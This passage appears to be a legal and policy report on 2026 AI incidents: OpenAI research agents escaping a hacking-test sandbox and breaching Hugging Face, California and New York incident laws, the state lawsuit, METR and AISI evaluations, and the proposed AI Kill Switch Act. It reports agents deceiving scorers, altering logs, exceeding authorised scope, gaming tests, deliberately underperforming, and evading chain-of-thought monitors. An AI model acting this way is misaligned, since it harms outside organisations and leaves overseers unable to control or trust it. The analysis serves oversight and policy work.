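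The Act applies to persons, so it does not cover the agents. It does cover companies, and a court normally determines a company's intent from that of its employees. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But OpenAI's employees decided to run a hacking test inside a sandbox, and none of them appears to have decided to enter Hugging Face's computers. To convict OpenAI based on what its agents were trying to do, a court would have to extend the rule about employees to software. The breach is close to what Nerantzi and Sartor call a hard AI crime, though their example involves a trading firm rather than an AI laboratory.

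A prosecutor might try to prove intent from the warnings. American courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge when a defendant believed that something was very probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. That is hard to show here. The June alert concerned activity within OpenAI's own research network, and the staff who let the run continue seem to have misjudged it rather than deliberately avoided learning more. The team that saw agents on the internet in May knew something more worrying, but the attack on Hugging Face was still six weeks away. All this looks like carelessness, which is not an offence under the Act. The case would have been different if OpenAI had left the agents running after 20 July, when it knew where they had been.

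Victims can also sue under the Act for their losses, but they must prove that the defendant violated it, so Hugging Face would face the same obstacle. The Act is therefore weakest where an AI system resists control most successfully, because a court is less likely to find intent when the developer directed or knew less of what the system did.

### AB 316 and the defence of autonomy

Much of civil law does not require intent. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence to recover the cost of rebuilding its systems, it would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Under AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, OpenAI could not defend the claim by arguing that the agents acted autonomously. The statute bars that defense for any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system.

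AB 316 in effect applies the old rule about the zoo and its tiger to AI, but without making the keeper automatically liable. The plaintiff still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still argue that someone else was partly to blame. Here OpenAI could point to the exposed credentials and the flaws in Hugging Face's software. A defendant can also argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which lets it rely on the AI's autonomy indirectly. OpenAI could say that no reasonable laboratory would have expected agents in separate sandboxes to organise themselves and attack an outside company to pass a test.

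That argument would have been credible in April, but by July OpenAI's staff had seen a message board, unauthorised internet access and an administrator-level takeover of an internal service. The company concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A plaintiff's lawyer would probably begin with these facts.

The statute also helps only a plaintiff who knows whom to sue. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, and it found out because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and said so. If the agents had belonged to a company that kept quiet, or had hidden their activity better, nobody could have sued, and AB 316's removal of a defence would have made no difference.

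### Which "critical safety incident" was it?

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, is the law that comes closest to addressing resistance directly. It requires developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not they are on the market. The research model behind the breach would count if it passed that threshold, which is plausible because OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

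The statute recognises four kinds of incident. The summary below follows the definitions as CounselStack, a legal database, reproduces them.

| Kind of incident | Further condition | The July breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without authority | Death or bodily injury results | No reported theft of weights and no reported injury |
| Harm results when a catastrophic risk comes about | The risk is of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | No reported harm on that scale |
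| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | This shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside certain evaluations | Arguable |

The breach fails the second test only because it did too little harm. A catastrophic risk must arise from one of several kinds of conduct, and OpenAI's agents engaged in two of them when they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The third test would count a runaway agent breaking one technician's arm as a critical safety incident, but it does not count hundreds of agents spending two and a half days inside another company's servers. The $1 billion threshold is also close to the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues set as the upper limit of mere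 "deviation". Like their scheme, the statute is based mostly on how much damage an AI system did and less on whether anyone could have stopped the system.

That leaves the fourth kind, which requires no injury and covers a model that deceives the developer "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception is sensible because laboratories test whether models will lie to them, and the state does not need a report each time one does. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. OpenAI's agents were also in an evaluation, but ExploitGym was designed to elicit the hacking of a target program, so the exception, as worded, does not protect OpenAI.

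OpenAI could argue that deception is part of hacking, so a test of hacking is also a test of deception. A court that accepted this looser reading would exempt almost everything that happens during a hacking test, including an escape from it. Even then, the exemption would not cover everything the agents did, because they first built a message board and reached the internet during training.

The other elements are harder to prove. The agents disguised commands and tried to alter logs, but mostly to deceive the scorer. Whether that is deception "against the frontier developer" depends on whether deceiving a company's software counts as deceiving the company. It seems reasonable to say it does, since the scorer reports to OpenAI, though a court may give weight to the finding that the agents rarely aimed their deception at people. A court would also have to decide whether the deception itself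 demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI publicly called the incident a "warning shot", which helps the state's case, but the disguised commands were small trials. The breach may well fit the fourth definition, but whether the law covers an event of this size should not depend on so close a reading.

### Deadlines and fines

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

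New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the breach. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 set those maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million. It would also have covered incidents in which a model acted on its own without a user's request, if they showed an increased risk of serious harm. That definition fits the July breach better than anything in SB 53. In negotiations with the governor, the legislature gave up much of this and moved the Act closer to California's law.

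A tighter deadline helps only if the clock starts early. Suppose that the breach was reportable and that both deadlines had applied. The report would have been due on these dates, depending on when one says that OpenAI discovered the incident:

| Date of discovery | Due under a 15-day rule | Due under a 72-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, first alert | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July, takeover of the internal service | 20 July | 8 July |
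| 20 July, link to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

Whether the state required a report within 72 hours or 15 days, the deadline would probably have started running only on 20 July. On 5 July OpenAI's staff thought they were dealing with a compromised internal service, and a duty to report an incident does not begin until the company knows what has happened. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, sooner than either rule would have required. If the deadlines had run from 5 July, the state would have heard by 8 July under the 72-hour rule, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Under the 15-day rule it would have heard a week after the attack ended.

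A duty of this kind also gives companies an incentive not to look very hard, as Reed and colleagues describe. The fines do little to offset this incentive. SB 53 defines a large developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest large developer.

### The Australian Medicare portal

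IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI's agents accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, before the Hugging Face breach. One of the sites was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, ten to fifteen weeks later.

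Hugging Face had found its intruder within days, so it could close the holes and replace its credentials. The Australian government did not know it had been breached, so it could not do the same or check whose records were involved while the evidence was still fresh. Even a strict American reporting law would not have given it earlier notice. Reports under SB 53 go to an emergency office in California, and reading another country's health data does not meet the law's definitions, which require an injury, enormous damage or deception of the developer.

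Australian law has its own computer offences, but the basic one requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which raises the same difficulty as the American Act. An Australian investigator would also need records and witnesses from a company in San Francisco. Meanwhile, Californian officials have included the allegation in a complaint under Californian law, as one example of a pattern of carelessness. A judgment against OpenAI there might make its testing safer for everyone, but it would not give the Australian government a remedy of its own.

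### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. Around the beginning of October, he served a subpoena that also included questions about other incidents (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In September, Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, was investigating several AI laboratories, and Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach.

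A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the research model as one that OpenAI "released". OpenAI had not released it, but the mistake is easy to make because people tend to think of a product as dangerous once it is on sale. Rules that applied only from a model's release would not have covered this breach.

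On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Both statutes are older and broader than SB 53 and the computer-crime laws, none of which appear on the title page of his complaint. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state can use it to enforce other laws indirectly. The state says that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control when it did not. A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Californian courts have extended the term from blocked roads to lead paint, and the state now wants to extend it to the unsafe testing of AI models.

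Neither claim depends on what the agents intended. The complaint dismisses talk of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. This is a straightforward application of the law of dangerous things. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. That is a fair objection to selective enforcement, but it does not answer the charge of carelessness. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

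The state asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents counts, the combined penalty is about $400,000, roughly the value of the free computing credits that METR estimates it used to investigate the breach. If each of the 700 agents counts, the combined penalty is $3.5 million. Even if a court counted every one of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, the two defendants together would owe $88 million.

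The other remedies could matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, and he wants a court order requiring it to change them. Such an order could work like the safeguard inspections described earlier, but a judge would have to know what standard to set for a sandbox. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it worked this out afterwards, on a case it already understood.

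On 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a human reviewer stepped in. In August, OpenAI had set its staff a target of pausing such activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If the allegation is right, OpenAI's detection had improved a great deal since July, but its response had not kept up.

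### Other laboratories

OpenAI is right that it is not alone: NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have been. In July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had found that its Claude models had breached three outside organisations during hacking tests the company had set up wrongly. METR had by then begun counting such events across the industry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts its tally at 44, including escapes from test environments, invented results and actions that went against what users wanted. These incidents vary widely in severity, and because the tally includes only what outsiders could document, it is a poor guide to how often they happen.

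### How far the law reached

One can read these events as a success for existing law. Four months after the breach, the responsible company was in court on claims that do not depend on whether an AI agent can have intentions. California needed no new statute to bring the case, and AB 316 shows that a legislature can rule out the most obvious defense, that the AI acted autonomously, in one sentence. On this reading, the agents' resistance did not change who was answerable. It may even have made the case easier, since evidence that a company cannot control its product is also evidence that it should not have been running it that way.

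The law depended heavily on OpenAI, however. Hugging Face could detect an intruder, but OpenAI identified it. The count of more than 80 losses of control comes from what OpenAI told the attorney general, and at the time of the lawsuit OpenAI had made only 27 incidents public. METR was independent in the sense that it took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but OpenAI chose the dates and questions the investigation covered and could remove non-public information. METR also says that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

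That kind of cooperation is fragile, especially now that the state is using OpenAI's disclosures against it. A prosecutor can legitimately do this, but it gives other companies a reason to stay silent unless the law penalises silence more heavily, and neither the injury thresholds in SB 53 nor its fines do that. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. In the deterrence formula, *p* was high for the attack on Hugging Face because the victim was a technology company with good detection tools and OpenAI came forward. It was lower for the Medicare portal, and it is close to zero for an incident that a developer never notices.

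The second reading seems to describe the breach better. The law reached the right company, and a court may yet make it test its models more safely. But a lawsuit in November came too late to change the decision to restart the tests on 7 July, which was the last good opportunity to prevent the attack. In September, Bonta himself had joined attorneys general of both parties in asking Congress to regulate the developers of large models. A power to order a model stopped, like the one in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, would not have been enough by itself, because no official knew on 7 July that there was anything to stop.

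## Safety tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Officials would depend less on a developer's own alarms if they knew, before a model ran, what it was likely to do. Evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, offer that knowledge. Auditors rely on them, a licensing body would compare their results with a threshold, and developers use them to decide whether to release a model. Continuous independent evaluation of the most capable models is one of the leading proposals in Congress, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

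Anyone who relies on a test assumes that the product will behave the same way in use. Crash tests support some conclusions about the cars on sale, because a car cannot detect whether a crash is a test. Emissions tests were less reliable. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the test and cleaned the exhaust only while the test ran, so for years officials certified diesel cars that exceeded the limits on the road. A language model can produce the same result without a dishonest engineer, if it detects signs that it is being tested and behaves differently.

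*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and argues that different remedies are needed when a system adjusts its behaviour to tests. A court can order a company to publish a simple scoring formula it has kept secret, but publishing every detail of a test does not help if the system adjusted to it. Rost made all the ratings in the comparison alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

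When a model succeeds in a capability test, the result is hard to dispute because the model did the task. A failure may only mean that the tester allowed too little time or that the model performed below its ability. Tests of what a model tends to do are less reliable, because both good and bad conduct may depend on the setting the model infers it is in.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

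In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. Task length means the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model can keep working. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. It exploited flaws in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbade, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

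| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way testers score cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It cheats on eight, and without cheating it solves four and fails eight. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length fall within the model's 50% horizon only if cheating counts as success.

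METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. The lowest depends on how well METR detected cheating and on the assumption that a model that cheated could not have done the task honestly. The highest equates finding the answer with solving the problem, and it is far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. The middle figure excludes the attempts that involved cheating, which removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so its interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

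METR still concluded, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. METR had relied more on the measured time horizon when it concluded that an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, posed little additional risk. It estimated that model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, and even the top of the range was under six hours. The conclusion about Sol may well be right, but a court reviewing a licence would find it harder to check than the earlier one.

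METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report's text before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### A licence threshold of 40 hours

If a statute required a licence for any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours, a working week, Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method but not under either of the others. The legislature would therefore have to put the scoring rule into the law.

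If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more scores lower, so the law would regulate it more lightly. If cheating counts as success, the law is more cautious, but a developer might need a licence because a tester had left the answers where the model could find them. A limit on cheating itself would be hard to set. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. Sol did so in 12.6% of them. METR adds that the rate can change with the wording of the task.

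A better rule might treat any model that testers cannot measure reliably as above the threshold, much as many countries penalise a driver who refuses a breath test. Sol would then have needed a licence because of its conduct in the test, even though METR did not think it exceptionally capable. That seems acceptable, but the rule would also reward a developer whose model learned to cheat without the testers noticing. SB 53 avoids this problem by basing its threshold on training computation, which a finished model cannot alter, but training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

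METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed incidents through internal monitoring and shared them, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones too. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer incidents, since that model might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR says traditional tests before release can't rule this out. One day after METR published this, OpenAI received the June alert about its hacking test and let the run continue.

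### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it as the share of runs in which the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that this share had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

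The newest figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work with AI models. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had Sol and Astra each write a new one, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, such as disabling monitoring or deleting stored data without asking, and Sol received 73.

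But Astra mentioned a test in its chain of thought in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which were real work. OpenAI then removed the tasks in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is decent evidence that awareness does not explain the whole improvement, although it does not account for awareness that the models never put into words.

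Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo said that, given this awareness and the short testing time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

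Apollo compared Astra's awareness with that of GPT-5.5 (27.7% at the high setting) because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought. AISI researchers had the same problem in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use. The researchers could read the full chain of thought of the three Anthropic models but not of GPT-5. A law that requires testing would need to give testers access to the chain of thought as well as to the model.

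An AI model may behave worse in a test than in real use, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which always behaved better under test. A regulator therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness simply by assuming that real conduct will be somewhat worse than the test result. Anthropic recreated one of its own security incidents in a simulation and found that two newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, the test may have exaggerated the danger, but in earlier incidents models had said the same about parts of a real environment. In an incident at AISI, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was behind 17 of the 19 actions, and Sol was involved in the other two.

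### What Astra's chain of thought reveals

All these measurements of awareness depend on what the model writes, and OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's did. To test this, OpenAI had Astra perform tasks while a second model, the monitor, judged whether Astra had, for example, taken a forbidden shortcut. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both.

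When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of text, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. It also generally did worse on Astra when it saw the full record. It did better on Astra than on Sol when it saw only the actions, although in one test this was because Astra hid its misconduct more clumsily. OpenAI did nothing in these tests to encourage Astra to evade the monitor.

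In other tests, OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. Astra could then deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, even by monitors built to detect this, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without setting off the most urgent level of alert. But a highly sensitive monitor that saw the full record caught almost all the sabotage. OpenAI also measured how well models can follow instructions about the form of their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. For texts of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%.

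These results show what Astra can do when asked. OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs for a task inside innocent-looking text. But in some cases, knowing about a monitor was enough for Astra to try to evade it, which OpenAI had not seen with Sol.

The deliberate underperformance is the most troublesome result for a licensing threshold, because a low score is evidence of low capability only if the model performed as well as it could. The trend also makes later figures for evaluation awareness harder to interpret. If the next model mentions tests less often, it may be recognising fewer of them or just writing less.

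Some outsiders worry that the decline will set a precedent. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, and that several safety experts fear other companies will copy and extend the design until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. If less readable models were cheaper to run, companies would have a financial reason not to follow a voluntary standard.

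### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI tested whether Astra would stay within its instructions when a task was very hard. It gave the model hacking challenges in a simulated setting where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other models imitated everything Astra could reach, so no real system was at risk. AISI had switched off the classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block dangerous hacking.

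Astra completed a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people use) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The targets were outside the scope of the test. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others. It often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval.

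OpenAI's own test, designed after the Hugging Face breach, suggests the opposite. It gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding system. At maximum effort, Sol pursued the shortcut 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. The two results are compatible because a model can avoid one kind of forbidden target and attack another. But OpenAI built its test around the last known failure, and AISI also based its test on past incidents. AISI says that discovering new kinds of failure is an urgent and open technical question.

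In AISI's view, the main limitation of its results is that Astra may have been aware of the simulation. The published rates also differ. OpenAI's system card gave an earlier AISI figure of 60 in 499 runs, or 12%, which fell to 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. The figure of 29.2% appeared on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, so an official who had to make a decision when the release began would have had only the earlier, lower results.

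AISI has also had trouble making capability tests that keep up with new models. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which had been public for about three months by then, succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI treats the results as a minimum because the models might achieve more with better tools or a larger budget.

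However, the network may have been easier to attack than a well-run company's. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in configuring the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. OpenAI replied, in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that customers get stricter safeguards. A regulator thus has to decide whether it is licensing the model or the product built around it. Most customers use the product, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran inside OpenAI with some of those safeguards off.

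### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, however, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the behaviour AISI had found in the previous version.

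Tests also changed how OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra. While still assessing the model, OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet its tightened security rules. It later rated the model "Critical" for hacking under its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities, after Astra had broken out of a web browser's protections and taken full control of a hardened operating system.

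These decisions are good evidence that a failed test can be useful even if the model knows about the test. A developer that sees a model exceed its authority has a reason to hold it back. If the model did so only because it thought the setting was unreal, holding it back delays the release unnecessarily but does no other harm. Here the delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in November. A passed test is a much weaker reason to release a model, since the model may behave well only during tests. No law required OpenAI to act on the failure, and a company under more commercial pressure could have released the model.

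### What the remedies would have to assume

METR proposes deeper access to a developer's internal systems to address the limits of testing before release. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. They could have this access and watch a model during training and everyday internal use, where it has fewer signs that it is being tested. The proposal depends on the company showing them what matters and letting them publish it, or at least report it to a regulator, and on somebody acting on their warnings.

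Interpretability research examines the numerical activity inside a model instead of the text it writes. OpenAI is investigating monitors based on this activity as an alternative to reading the chain of thought. Researchers would first have to learn what deception looks like inside the model, probably from examples they had staged, and then assume that deception nobody staged looks the same. This again assumes that a model in use resembles the model under test. Rost doubts that even full access to a model's weights and training logs would solve the problem.

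Monitoring after release relies less on prediction because it is based on what the model does in use. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra that involves tools. The monitor must still detect misconduct, and someone must respond before the harm is irreversible. In OpenAI's simulation, serious flags appeared in 0.063% of tasks. At that rate, a service handling a million tasks a day would produce about 630 serious flags, though OpenAI cautions that its internal tasks are not a direct guide to outside use. Such monitoring also works only while the developer runs the model, and AISI warns that it may become less reliable as models become harder to oversee.

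A safety case combines such evidence into what AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The developer would have to make this argument. For an AI agent, it might argue that the model cannot carry out a serious attack, that the model would not attempt one, or that monitoring would stop it in time. In November 2024, AISI published a template for the first of these arguments, applied to hacking. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability Critical, so it could not use that argument, and a safety case for Astra would have to rely on the model's conduct and the monitoring.

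Two safeguards protect much better together if they fail independently. Suppose that a model attempts a serious breach in one task in 1,000 and that the monitor misses one attempt in ten. If the attempts and misses are unrelated, one task in 10,000 ends in an undetected breach. But if the model makes an attempt only when it can tell that the monitor will miss it, one task in 1,000 ends in an undetected breach, the same as with no monitor. A developer could not show that the failures are independent by multiplying two test results. It would have to test the model and the monitor together, using a model that is trying to evade the monitor, as OpenAI did in its sabotage tests.

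In a safety case, the developer must write down and defend the assumption that a model will behave in use as it did under test, although this cannot remove the assumption. If the law puts the burden of proof on the developer, a regulator who finds the defence unconvincing can refuse a licence without first proving that the model is dangerous.

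## Shutdown by government order and the AI Kill Switch Act

If a model passes its tests but proves dangerous after release, a government can still try to have it stopped. This requires shutdown power, the legal authority to order a model stopped and the technical means to do so. Journalists and legislators usually call this a kill switch. The United States government successfully used something close to it in June 2026.

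### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. The government heard of their report, and Anthropic received an order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June.

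The order relied on export controls, the laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Under these laws, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic therefore had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. Because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it cut off all its customers (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

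Anthropic complied with the order but thought it was a mistake. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published the same day, it objected that the letter gave no details of the government's concern and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Over the next two weeks it trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order.

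Anthropic obeyed the order at once, even though it disagreed. Its models ran in data centres where the company and its partners could cut off access. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the suspension extended to partner platforms such as Amazon's. Disconnecting users from a data centre is the simplest kind of kill switch, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, whereas a model on a customer's own machine is harder to reach. The episode is good evidence that an order can bind a company. However, the government was worried about what people might do with Fable 5, and nobody reported that either model did anything to stay online, so the episode offers almost no evidence about a system that resists.

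The order also did not require a full shutdown. It restricted access by foreign nationals, so it did not forbid Anthropic's American staff from running the models internally. A similar order would have done little about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because most of them ran on a research model that had no customers to cut off.

Law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that the government has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national security asset but no coherent legal framework for using that power, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic made a similar complaint. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

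### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a statute on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives lists it as H.R. 9917. The text that Lieu's office posted, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is a draft from ten days earlier, with these main terms:

| Subject | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Companies | Those that run a covered AI system, offer it to others as a service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
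| AI systems | Those whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices |
| Technical capability | The company must be able to stop the system running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down |
| Reports | The company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it |
| Emergency orders | The Secretary of Homeland Security may order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
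| Fines | Up to $2 million a day for a violation, or $20 million a day for a violation of the emergency provisions |

All these duties fall on the company. Regulators could most easily enforce the duty to maintain the technical capability, because an inspector could ask for a demonstration in advance. The draft does not require such demonstrations, although the Secretary could perhaps add them when writing the detailed rules.

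The emergency power depends on a "covered incident", and the draft lists four kinds. In the first, an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. In the third, it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

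Of the incidents the draft defines, only the one based on deaths or economic damage requires anyone to be harmed. The draft therefore deals with resistance more directly than California's SB 53, under which a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. But the draft is also so broad that, read literally, it would require large developers to report a great many small errors. For example, OpenAI's agent Operator was arguably pursuing a goal its user did not intend when it made its unrequested grocery purchase. An emergency order must be proportionate, which would presumably protect a company from a shutdown over such a purchase, but this requirement does not limit the duty to report.

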